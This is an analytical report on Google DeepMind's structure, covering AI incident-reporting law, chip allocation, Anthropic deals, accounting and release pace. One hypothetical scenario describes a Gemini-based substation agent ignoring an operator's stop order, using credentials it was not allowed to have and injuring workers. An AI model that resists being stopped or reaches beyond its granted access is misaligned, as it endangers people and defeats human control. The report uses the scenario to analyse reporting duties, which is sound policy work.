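The defence that Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably fail under California's SB 53, because an experimental model that anyone can use for free is available to third parties, and most of those people want help with their own tasks. SB 53 did not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, which came before the law took effect. In the EU, Google has until August 2027 to make its older models comply, but Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 had to comply from the start.

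SB 53 also covers some risks from models that Google has not released. Google must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Google must report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. The law did not apply when Google released Argon and Carbon. For a limited release in 2027, Google will face much the same argument in New York as in California about whether its first customers are evaluating the model or using it.

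### An incident that a cloud customer notices first

Suppose a European electricity company builds an agent on Gemini through Google Cloud to adjust equipment at its substations. On Monday 11 January 2027, an operator tells the agent to stop. It continues, using a second set of login details it was not supposed to have. The agent overloads and destroys several large transformers, injuring two workers and leaving a district without normal power for months.

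At 11:00, the company reports to Google Cloud that Gemini did not stop when ordered to and that people are hurt. The incident probably meets the European, California and New York definitions. In Europe, it counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition includes loss of control of a frontier model resulting in injury, and New York's is similar. Neither state limits its definition to harm within its borders, so Google should assume it has to report to both.

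| Latest time to report, counting from 11:00 on Monday | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 11:00, if there is still an imminent danger to life | An appropriate police or public safety authority, under California's law |
| Wednesday 13 January | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, the national authority |
| Thursday 14 January, 11:00 | New York's new AI office |
| Tuesday 26 January | California's Office of Emergency Services |

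The deadlines depend on what Google knows, and a company is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A deadline may therefore start to run when a support engineer opens the customer's message, so Google can't safely count from the day the news reaches Google DeepMind or the legal department.

The process is most likely to fail with that engineer. Under the cloud contract the customer is solely responsible for what its agent does, so the natural response is to file the case as the customer's mistake. Google still has a duty to report what its model did, whoever has to pay under the contract. Google Cloud therefore needs a simple rule that any report of injury, infrastructure damage or an agent that won't stop goes to an incident team within the hour, before anyone decides who was at fault.

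On Monday afternoon, the incident team would have to help the customer shut down the agent and find out whether anyone was still in danger. It would also need to call in Google DeepMind, whose staff can judge whether the model evaded control or merely misread an instruction. It should also tell Google's lawyers, who can prepare the reports while the investigation continues.

Evidence may be hard to get. If the electricity company's master agreement exempts it from abuse logging, Google probably has no log of the prompts. The company may have complete records, but Google would have to ask for them and might need permission to show them to Google DeepMind. An engineer there could easily wait a day to see what the agent was told.

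Under the European code, Google may have to report the disruption once it has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused it, even without a complete explanation. The initial report can be brief. One person needs the authority to send it by Tuesday evening, even if the lab and Google Cloud disagree about the cause. Google has not named such a person. The framework mentions monitoring and reporting incidents but sets no internal deadline for passing them on.

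By Wednesday, Google DeepMind should also have checked whether the same fault could appear elsewhere, since the model may be running in Chrome, in the Gemini app and in thousands of other businesses' agents. If Google DeepMind finds a flaw in the model, the product teams need to restrict their own agents, and Google may have to reopen the model's safety case.

The New York report is due on Thursday morning and can use much of the same material. California allows more time, but Google would have little reason to wait, since its three reports need to be consistent. The European code also requires Google to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

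European cybersecurity rules also require operators of essential services, including the electricity company, to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, so a national authority might hear about Gemini's role before Google has reported anything.

If an agent's bad advice led to a single death in Europe, the code would normally give Google ten days to report it. The same death in California or New York would probably not count as a critical safety incident, unless Google had lost control of the model or the death was part of a much larger catastrophe. The American laws would therefore not require Google to report most harm of the kind alleged in the lawsuits over the Gemini app.

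If the electricity company had built its agent on Claude instead, Anthropic would have to report the incident. Google Cloud might still be the first to hear of it, and its support staff would need to warn Anthropic in time for it to meet the deadlines.

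## How chips and costs are divided

Anthropic competes with Google DeepMind, but it also sells Claude through Google Cloud and relies on Google's chips to train and run it. Google uses the same family of chips to train Gemini and generate answers in Search, and it doesn't have enough to meet demand.

### Why chips are so scarce

A chip that is training Gemini can't process a customer's query at the same time, and Google can't quickly buy enough chips to end the shortage. In an interview published in October 2026, Pichai said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead and that its present supply reflects choices he made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A new customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get any.

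Even so, spending is rising fast. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows that it spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported a record $51.4 billion for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to about $132 billion. Most of this pays for technical infrastructure, including buildings and networks as well as chips. (The $91–93 billion plan that 肖 gives for 2026 was the figure for 2025.) Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, so money is becoming a limit too.

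Three uses compete for the chips. Google DeepMind needs them to train new versions of Gemini and to test research ideas, some of which work only at a large scale.

Google also needs chips to run finished models, and it needs more as demand grows. Traffic through its model APIs rose from about 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute in one quarter, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). At that rate, it would more than triple in a year. Efficiency gains offset much of this growth. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that it had cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78 per cent over 2025, enough to do about four and a half times as much work for the same money.

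The remaining use is cloud customers' own computing. Most of these customers rent chips in Google's data centres. A few have bought whole TPU systems to install elsewhere, and Alphabet began to record revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026. Google can reuse a rented chip when the contract ends, but not one it has sold.

Google may also find it harder to move chips between uses in future. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) described separate eighth-generation TPUs for training models and for running them. Specialised chips should do each job more cheaply, but Google has to choose how many of each to order long before it knows what the units will need.

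### Researchers competing for TPUs

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Google's AI researchers were competing for TPUs with one another, with Search and with paying customers. The Star carries the full article under the title *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*.

Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's lab, noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell who was winning a board game from photographs of the board. He wanted to build AI that understood images better but concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google. He left and founded a start-up, Elorian, to work on the problem.

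Ioannis Antonoglou, who left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training. Anna Goldie said Google offered her more computing power to persuade her to stay. She left anyway. Her start-up now has about as much as Google had offered, and she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Before the 2023 merger, Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues sometimes pooled their credits or used those of someone on holiday. Google DeepMind now asks researchers to spend most of their time on one main project and gives the computing power to the project, according to 肖's summary of a report in The Information. A project that uses up its allowance may have to borrow computing power from another team and repay it with favours, such as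 help with debugging.

Google still keeps a pool of chips for individual researchers, but Dai told Bloomberg that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024, one training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips therefore tend to choose short-term questions that could improve the next version of Gemini.

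Google didn't deny that researchers have to compete for computing power. It replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing power to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research.

Most of the people Bloomberg named now run start-ups, so they have an interest in presenting Google as a hard place to do research. But their accounts are specific and agree with one another. They are weaker evidence that cloud customers are taking chips from the lab, because the 2024 pause resulted from training a Google model and Antonoglou left before Anthropic announced its largest TPU plans. These cases mainly show work on Gemini crowding out other research. Some current and former employees told Bloomberg that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers, but the article gives no example of a project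 that Google stopped to serve a customer.

### The executives who allocate computing power

The Information reported on 19 December 2025, in *Inside the Balancing Act Over Google's Compute Crunch*, that Google had convened a group of top executives "earlier this year" to deal with the shortage. The leaders of its product areas had struggled to agree on where the chips should go. 肖 says Google formed the group in December, probably mistaking the article's date for the date the group was formed.

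According to 肖's summary, its members are the heads of Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, and Search and advertising, along with the chief financial officer. In 2025 they were Kurian, Hassabis, Fox and Anat Ashkenazi. Kavukcuoglu has presumably held Google DeepMind's seat since August 2026, though Google has not confirmed this.

The committee decides which uses get priority. It is unclear whether the committee votes, how often it meets or what happens when its members disagree. Three of its four members run businesses or research that need chips, so each has a reason to argue for a larger share. The fourth, the finance chief, has no such reason but may well prefer uses with predictable income.

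Pichai can presumably settle disputes, since the members answer to him. The newsletter Arpu reports that he spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing power individual teams and projects use. In December 2025 Google made Amin Vahdat its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting to Pichai (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*). Vahdat oversees the construction that determines how much computing power there will be to share. Cai reported that Brin also has informal influence over where resources go.

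In his October interview, Pichai said Google allocates computing power to Google DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses. He called this "forgoing short-term revenues", but as EconoTimes noted, he didn't estimate how much revenue or how many chips were involved.

This is compatible with the researchers' complaints. Even if the lab comes first, most of its share may go to training Gemini, leaving little for researchers with unusual ideas. Pichai was also describing how Google plans, not what it does when a plan turns out to be wrong. If the lab later finds that it needs twice as many chips, Google may already have promised the spare ones to a customer.

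Computing shortages can also affect paying customers. Google told Meta in March 2026 that it was limiting Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked the computing power to meet the demand, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tech Brew's *Meta’s too hungry for Gemini*. The limit reportedly delayed some of Meta's AI projects.

### Google's deals with Anthropic

Google both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* gives the terms mostly in gigawatts of electrical power needed by the chips. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

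| Part of the arrangement | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google's investment in Anthropic | Up to $40 billion | Not given |
| TPU capacity included in the investment deal | 5 gigawatts | Over five years |
| Access to Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU | Up to 1 million chips | Not given |
| TPU capacity already being supplied | 1 gigawatt | 2026 |
| Further TPU capacity through Broadcom, a chip company | 3.5 gigawatts | From 2027 |

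Some of these figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. The plan for a million chips, for example, is older than the others. Pichai welcomed it in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), months before The Next Web described it as part of the investment deal. Google's $40 billion investment and Anthropic's use of a million chips are also upper limits, so the actual amounts may be lower.

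Even so, the amounts of computing capacity going to Anthropic are large compared with Google's own growth. The Next Web reports that Google has been bringing "well over a gigawatt" of new AI capacity online in 2026, and Anthropic is receiving one gigawatt in the same year. Google's figure is too vague to calculate Anthropic's share of the new capacity, and some of the TPUs Anthropic uses may be outside Google's data centres.

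Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Anthropic pays Google for computing power, so some of Google Cloud's revenue from Anthropic may in effect be Google's own money coming back. The revenue is still real, because Anthropic also has customers who pay for Claude, but it is a less reliable sign of outside demand than the same amount from a customer Google hasn't invested in, such as a bank.

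### The case for and against supplying a rival

The simplest argument for the deals is revenue. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Kurian told investors that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). He didn't say how much of the growth came from Anthropic.

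Large customers also help show that Google's chips work. Most AI developers outside Google know Nvidia's chips better, and a company choosing hardware for several years wants evidence before it picks an alternative. A demanding developer like Anthropic provides it and may find faults that Google can correct in the next generation.

The investment is also a hedge. If businesses prefer Claude to Gemini, Google loses sales of its own model but earns money from Anthropic's use of chips and from its stake in the company. Alphabet recorded net gains of $99.0 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter, mainly from SpaceX and an unnamed private company. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) names Anthropic and SpaceX as sources of the gain. Such gains are largely unrealized, and in the third quarter Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings.

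The main argument against the deals is that they use chips the lab could have had. More chips would let researchers test more ideas at once and get results sooner. They might also persuade some researchers to stay, as Google evidently believed when it made its offer to Goldie. The deals also supply chips to a company that uses them to build competing models.

Google is probably helping its rival Anthropic to some extent by supplying it with chips. If Google had refused, Anthropic could still have bought chips elsewhere, but Pichai says the shortage affects the whole industry, so Anthropic might have got fewer chips or got them later.

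In any given month, the number of chips is more or less fixed, so a chip that Anthropic uses is unavailable to Gemini. Over several years, though, Anthropic's contracts can increase the supply, because Google can order more chips when it knows somebody will pay for them. At the end of September, Alphabet had $567.7 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet recorded as revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Google would have had trouble justifying its current level of construction without those contracts.

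The long-term argument is convincing only if Google keeps enough of the extra capacity for itself. Neither the committee's decisions nor the lab's share of the chips is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the lab has gained or lost from the deals overall.

### Where the costs and profits appear

Alphabet reports Google's results in two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud, but includes the cost of developing Gemini in neither. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* places "development costs of our general AI models" in a separate category called Alphabet-level activities. Its annual report for 2025 likewise describes centralised research on the frontier models that serve its businesses. Alphabet-level activities used to be called unallocated corporate costs, and Alphabet put DeepMind's costs there in 2023.

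| Item | Where Alphabet reports it |
|---|---|
| Developing Gemini | Alphabet-level activities |
| Subscriptions that give consumers access to the best Gemini models | Google Services |
| Gemini Enterprise and the Agent Platform | Google Cloud |
| Workspace for businesses | Google Cloud |
| Renting computing power and selling TPU systems | Google Cloud |
| Changes in the value of shares in other companies | Other income, outside operating profit |

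Google Cloud's reported profit therefore excludes the cost of developing Gemini. Its third-quarter operating income of $11.12 billion came from customers, but it overstates how much Google earned from selling Gemini to businesses after development costs.

This arrangement makes Google Cloud look more profitable, and the lab more expensive, than they would if each business paid for its share of Gemini. The lab runs the Gemini app, but the subscriptions count as revenue for Google Services. The arrangement is not necessarily misleading, because the same model runs in Search, the Gemini app and thousands of companies' software, and any division of the training cost between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

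Alphabet's total spending on research and development doesn't show the cost of Gemini either, because it covers engineers and equipment across the company. It was $35.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $27.4 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet generally records revenue from rented computing power as the customer uses it, but it records most of the revenue from selling a TPU system when the customer takes control of the hardware. It expects the great majority of revenue from its current TPU system contracts in 2027. A sale can therefore raise Google Cloud's results in a single quarter, while the effect of having fewer chips for research may take years to appear.

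### A signed contract and an uncertain experiment

These accounts could affect who gets to use Google's chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that Google has a group of chips that costs $60 million a year to run. A customer offers $100 million to rent them for the year. The lab wants them for an experiment that has a 10 per cent chance of producing an improvement worth $1.5 billion and will otherwise produce nothing.

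| | Contract | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips | $60 million | $60 million |
| Income | $100 million | 10% chance of $1.5 billion |
| Average result | $40 million profit | $90 million profit |
| Most likely result | $40 million profit | $60 million loss |
| Where the cost appears | Google Cloud | Alphabet-level activities |
| Where any income appears | Google Cloud | Google Services and Google Cloud |

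The experiment is the better choice on average. A 10 per cent chance of earning $1.5 billion gives an expected income of $150 million, which leaves $90 million after paying for the chips. But nine times out of ten the lab would spend $60 million and earn nothing from it. If the experiment succeeded, other parts of Google would report most of the income, perhaps several years later. The contract gives Google Cloud a profit it can report this year.

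Apart from the accounts, the uncertainty of research makes the choice difficult. The experiment is worth more than the contract only if its chance of success is above about 6.7 per cent, and nobody can estimate the odds of a new research idea that precisely. A sceptical executive who puts them at 5 per cent would choose the contract and could be right. 肖 makes a similar point, that Google can easily calculate the value of a multi-year contract but not the return on frontier research.

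Central accounting can also protect the lab. If Google Cloud and Search had to pay for Gemini's development out of their own profits, their managers would have a reason to demand cheaper research and quick results. Google may also use different figures internally from those it publishes. Pichai's rule that the lab comes first sensibly corrects for the bias in the example, but it works better for a Gemini training run that everyone expects to matter than for an idea like Dai's.

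### Computing power for safety work

It is unclear whether Google reserves any computing power for safety research or evaluations. The priority Pichai gives the lab's research could include safety work, but he didn't mention it separately in the reported parts of his interview. None of the known members of the allocation committee works mainly on safety. The head of the lab could argue for safety work there, but also needs chips to make Gemini more capable.

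Safety tests before a release probably have some protection from chip shortages. The Frontier Safety Framework requires them before the release of most new frontier models, so the lab has to find chips for them or delay the launch. But the framework lets Google decide how thorough the tests are. Testers who are short of chips might give a model less time to reason, try fewer attacks or run each test only a few times. Any of these could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

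Long-term safety research isn't tied to a product launch that would help it get chips. A project to understand how a model reaches its decisions may need many chips and produce nothing that goes into the next version of Gemini. Such a project is in much the same position as those that researchers described to Bloomberg. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and now does this kind of safety research at the start-up Goodfire, told Bloomberg that some researchers at top labs work on language models mainly because they wouldn't get chips otherwise. He was speaking about AI research in general, so his remark doesn't show that Google gave safety projects too little computing power.

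Safeguards in products also use chips. When a second model checks each action the Chrome agent takes, Google has to run both. A more capable checker might catch more mistakes, but it would cost more and slow the agent down. Product teams therefore have to weigh safety against the same chip shortage, even after the lab has finished its tests.

Google could settle much of this by publishing the share of the lab's computing power that goes to safety work and naming who can reduce that share when a training run needs more chips.

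## Whether the split slows Google down

Google DeepMind supplies one family of models to Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and the rest of the company. Some critics think this arrangement slows Google down. They say the lab has to deal with approvals and internal disputes, several units build similar tools, and the people who build a model learn of its failures late. Others think it makes Google faster, because the company can offer a finished model to billions of people on launch day, which few rivals can do.

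Both views could be right, since finishing a model and delivering it are different jobs. Google has delivered many of its models quickly since late 2025, but it has been much less reliable at finishing its flagship models.

### The record from November 2025 to November 2026

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 through the Gemini app, AI Studio and its cloud platform. Subscribers in the United States could also use it in Search's AI Mode that day, and Google said it had never before put a new Gemini model into Search at launch. Fortune (2025) reported immediate praise for the model's reasoning and coding. According to 肖, Hassabis told Fortune early in 2026 that it had taken 12 to 18 months to get the lab working as the company's engine room.

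Within months Google had fallen behind again. The table gives scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. "Flash" is Google's name for a range of smaller, cheaper models.

| Release | Model | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Briefly ahead of rivals |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 points by the time Argon appeared |
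| May and July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | Neither clearly matched OpenAI or Anthropic |
| 2 September 2026 | Two Gemini 3.8 models | 41 points for 3.8 Flash |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 points on a revised index, in first place |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 51 points, or 54 at its highest effort setting |
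| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 points, in third place |

Artificial Analysis revised the index on 27 October, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable. The revision lowered Argon's score from 53 to 50.

Carbon's lead was short. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on 28 October, when only selected users had access. Carbon opened to paying customers on 10 November, and by 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer, had overtaken it. Paying customers therefore had the top-ranked model for about a week at most.

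Neon scored one point more than Carbon did by then. Its average task also cost 17 per cent less and took about 21 minutes instead of 36, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon also ranked high on tests chosen by other firms. It came second on the Vals Index, which covers office work, and third on the Agent Arena Index, according to 智东西's Chinese report *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (2026).

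The recovery surprised some specialists. In August, 12 weeks before Carbon took first place, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of catching up again had "dropped to zero". It blamed departures and poor allocation of computing power, and thought the cloud business had won the contest for chips.

### Why the flagship was late in 2026

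At its developer conference in May, Google released no new Pro model, which is larger than Flash, but promised one for later. Woo's *Google Pitches Its AI Coding Tools as the Cost-Effective Option* reports that Google promoted 3.5 Flash and Antigravity to programmers who wanted to save money.

Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but missed that date and another in mid-July. Two people told Cai that by August the delay had reached two months because the model still trailed rivals in internal tests of coding and other skills. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* relayed a similar Bloomberg account, based on ten current and former employees.

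Google missed August too. When Argon appeared at the end of September, Artificial Analysis described it as the lab's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. It is unclear whether Google dropped 3.5 Pro or reused the work in Gemini 4.

Several writers blamed the organisation. A commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed the lag in coding to "a confounding tangle of red tape" rather than to Google's technology. Siegler, a technology writer, argued that Google had once been afraid to release what it had built, but that bureaucracy was now the problem.

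*谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, is more specific. The report, which appears to draw on the Reuters story, says that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's leaders left coding without enough resources, and that Google's procedures were slower than its competitors'.

Only some of these problems concern the division between the lab, the product teams and Google Cloud. The chip shortage is the clearest example, because the lab shares its supply with Search and cloud customers. The disagreement among Gemini's leaders was within the lab, and any company of Google's size may have slow procedures.

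The immediate reason for the delay is also evidence against blaming approvals. If 3.5 Pro wrote worse code than its rivals, a faster launch review would only have let Google release a weaker model sooner.

### How quickly finished models reach people

The release of Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the best evidence that Google can move fast with this structure. *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google released it on 12 November in the API, AI Studio, Search and the free version of the Gemini app. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced that Search was getting the model worldwide. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) says the new visual answers would work in every language that AI Mode supports.

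The Search team must have prepared for the launch beforehand, while the model still belonged only to the lab. The split between the two units therefore need not delay a release if they plan it together.

Google can give billions of people a good model at once, but its strongest models reach far fewer. Argon and Carbon went to cybersecurity defenders first, and Neon came to Search late and only for subscribers. Cost is probably a large part of the reason, since Hydrogen costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Neon and a standard price of $4 for Carbon.

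Companies with other structures can also release models quickly. In September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI also reaches a very large public through ChatGPT, so Google's advantage in distribution is clearer over Anthropic than over OpenAI.

### Coding tools as a test case

Coding is where critics most often blame the split, because several parts of Google have made tools for programmers.

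| Tool | Main use | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Agents that write and change software | Google DeepMind |
| AI Studio | Trying out Gemini and buying API access | Google DeepMind |
| Android Studio | Writing Android apps | Android |
| Gemini Code Assist | Help inside a programmer's usual editor | Google Cloud in 2025 |
| Jules | An agent that does coding tasks in the background | Google Labs in 2025 |
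| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Building and managing a company's own agents | Google Cloud |

The tools are not identical, but a programmer who wanted Gemini to fix a bug could have chosen any of several. The duplication may have harmed Google beyond the wasted work, because each team sees only its own users' problems and outsiders may not know which tool Google intends to keep improving.

The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg story from April, reported that Google was working to unite some of its coding projects under one banner to speed up progress, so the company evidently saw a problem. Antigravity now has a command-line version that does much the same job as Gemini CLI, which Google released in 2025. This suggests that Antigravity is the common brand. The current status of Code Assist and Jules is unconfirmed.

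Gemini's coding results then improved quickly. Argon scored 57 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work. That was 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still behind three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

By November, Neon had caught up. Running in Antigravity, it scored 59 on that index, against 58 for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference is too small to matter, but Neon cost much less, averaging $6.86 a task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable.

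Google achieved this while its coding products were still divided between at least the lab, Android and Google Cloud. Bringing some tools together may have helped, but a complete merger wasn't necessary.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic learn faster

肖 makes the most detailed case against Google's arrangement. To improve a coding agent, 肖 argues, a company needs to see how professional programmers work in large codebases, where the agent fails and how they fit it into their routines. Google Cloud has most of those customers, and Google DeepMind, which builds both the model and Antigravity, struggles to get their feedback in time. OpenAI and Anthropic group their consumer, coding and business products more closely around the model, so feedback reaches the model's developers more directly.

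The argument is plausible, particularly for failures that a customer has to explain. If a bank's engineers complain that Gemini keeps breaking their tests, a Google Cloud account manager may need to find the right person in another division. At Anthropic, the same complaint crosses fewer organizational boundaries.

But Google had already removed one of these boundaries. AI Studio joined Google DeepMind in January 2025, and the lab also runs the programming tool Antigravity. Putting the model and the tool in the same unit did not stop Google from falling behind in coding during 2026.

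The comparison also exaggerates how much OpenAI and Anthropic can learn directly. Like Google, both have promised business customers that they won't train on their data by default. Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' clouds, where another firm may stand between it and the customer.

Google's priorities may affect its speed more than the distance between its teams. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to employees, Google hadn't put agentic coding first. Anthropic had, and that choice would probably have given it an advantage even if its teams had worked less closely together. 肖's comparison can't separate the two effects, because the companies with closer teams were also the ones that had concentrated on coding.

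Google has tried to get more feedback from its own staff. Pichai told the podcast Hard Fork that internal use of Antigravity was doubling every week and helping to improve the models. Use must have been low at first, since doubling every week for ten weeks would multiply it about a thousandfold. Google's engineers can report problems to the lab without contractual restrictions, but they work with the company's own unusual systems and may not notice what frustrates a programmer at a bank.

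The lab seems to benefit from owning Antigravity. On the day it released Hydrogen, Google launched Orchestrator, an Antigravity feature that switches between Hydrogen and Carbon during a task. In Google's tests, Orchestrator came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24 per cent less of a user's quota. Google also measures how often models make things up in Antigravity, and 智东西 reports that Neon had the lowest rate of any Gemini model so far.

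### Other explanations for the delays and the recovery

The division between the lab, the products and the cloud was much the same when Google led in November 2025, fell behind in the summer and led again in October, so it can't by itself explain those changes. It could still have delayed every model somewhat, but there is no version of Google without the split to compare with.

In October, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment. If computing power did help, the lab got enough for at least one major model, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's view that Google Cloud had won. Google probably allocated much of that power before August, since training a flagship takes months. "Organisational investment" is vaguer, but it could mean moving more people onto Gemini, which would change the lab's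 priorities but not its relationship with the rest of Google.

Besides Shazeer and Jumper, the lab lost Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who both had key roles in building Gemini. People told Axios that the Pentagon deal often came up in exit interviews, and some blamed burnout on feeling a step behind. Google disputed the account, according to The Next Web's *Google's Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026).

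These losses may have slowed 3.5 Pro, but they are hard to reconcile with the recovery, because Argon appeared eight weeks after Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left. But they and others who had left may have done much of the work on Argon, in which case their absence will affect later models.

*Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini 4 in August. By then he had overseen model development for more than a year, so he shares responsibility for the delay as well as any credit for the recovery.

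He gained the final say over the lab's major decisions, and Gemini's three other technical leaders had all left. If disagreements among the leaders had left coding short of resources, having fewer leaders could have sped up the later models, although no one involved has confirmed that it did.

The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes a CNBC journalist who thought the new focus would divert attention from more ambitious, uncertain research. 肖 worries that frequent releases encourage the lab to chase small benchmark gains, while breakthroughs need time for work with no obvious result.

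**AI-assisted research.** In late November, Kavukcuoglu said that using AI to help develop newer models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. But Google's rivals also use AI in their research, so this explains faster progress across the industry better than why Google caught up.

智东西 also links the rapid releases to self-improving AI. It cites a 13 November paper on a method called Self-Improvement Memory, by researchers from Google's cloud AI group, Google DeepMind and Pennsylvania State University. Three of the four Gemini 4 models were already out by then, so the paper is weak evidence about how Google developed them. It does show that researchers from the cloud AI group and DeepMind can work together.

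Computing power and a narrower focus on coding are the most convincing explanations for the recovery. Both depend partly on how Google divides resources between its units, but neither required Google to combine the units.

### What near-monthly releases ask of safety review

On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, Pichai said that releasing models almost every month was part of the plan for Gemini 4, according to 肖. That would mean about 12 a year. Google went faster in autumn 2026, when its four launches came 28, 15 and 6 days apart. The average gap was about 16 days, which would come to roughly 22 launches over a full year.

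The table shows how much time each full assessment would get if one team worked on one model at a time.

| Pace | Every release needs one | Half of releases need one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 releases a year | 12 assessments, about 30 days each | 6 assessments, about 61 days each |
| 22 releases a year | 22 assessments, about 16 days each | 11 assessments, about 33 days each |

Google can assess several models at once, so these are not the real durations, but running assessments in parallel takes more people and chips. Suppose a full assessment takes six weeks, an invented figure. Twelve a year would require 72 weeks of work, so on average between one and two would be under way at any time. At 22 a year, the average would be about two and a half. The same specialists might have to judge one model's cyber abilities while testing the safeguards on the next.

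The Frontier Safety Framework lets Google skip the full assessment for some later versions of a model. Applied to Gemini 4, its rules would probably produce different answers for different models:

- Argon needed a full assessment as the first of a new generation.
- Carbon scored nine points more than Argon and was especially strong in cybersecurity. It very likely needed another, even if the two share the same main training run.
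- Hydrogen performed at about Argon's level. If it came from the same training run, Google could reasonably have relied on lighter tests. If Google trained it separately, the framework's definition would make it a new model.
- Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, so it is the strongest candidate for a lighter check, again provided that they share a training run.

It is unclear how these models are related, so outsiders can't tell which rule applied to Hydrogen or Neon.

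A small gain in test scores can also hide a larger change in risk, because a capability index doesn't measure how many people can use a model or how much it costs to use. Hydrogen is weaker than Carbon, but Google gave it to anyone with the free Gemini app, without the period of restricted access that Carbon had, so more people could try to misuse it. A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money.

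Many small releases could add up to a large change that no single assessment catches. The framework requires comparing each version with the last fully assessed one, but this guards against the problem only if staff set the threshold for a new assessment low enough.

Product teams have more repetitive work. If each of 12 models goes into the Gemini app, Search, AI Studio, Antigravity and the Agent Platform, Google has to check 60 combinations of model and product in a year. Google can automate some checks, but each product has its own instructions, tools and users. The split affects review most here, because the lab can approve a model once while the other teams have to repeat their tests every time.

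Faster replacement also leaves less time to learn from real use. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app 36 days after Argon's general release. The team may learn within hours that a model gives dangerous instructions, but it may replace a model before finding out that it gradually encourages a lonely user's delusions. The team would then be studying conversations with a model no longer in the app.

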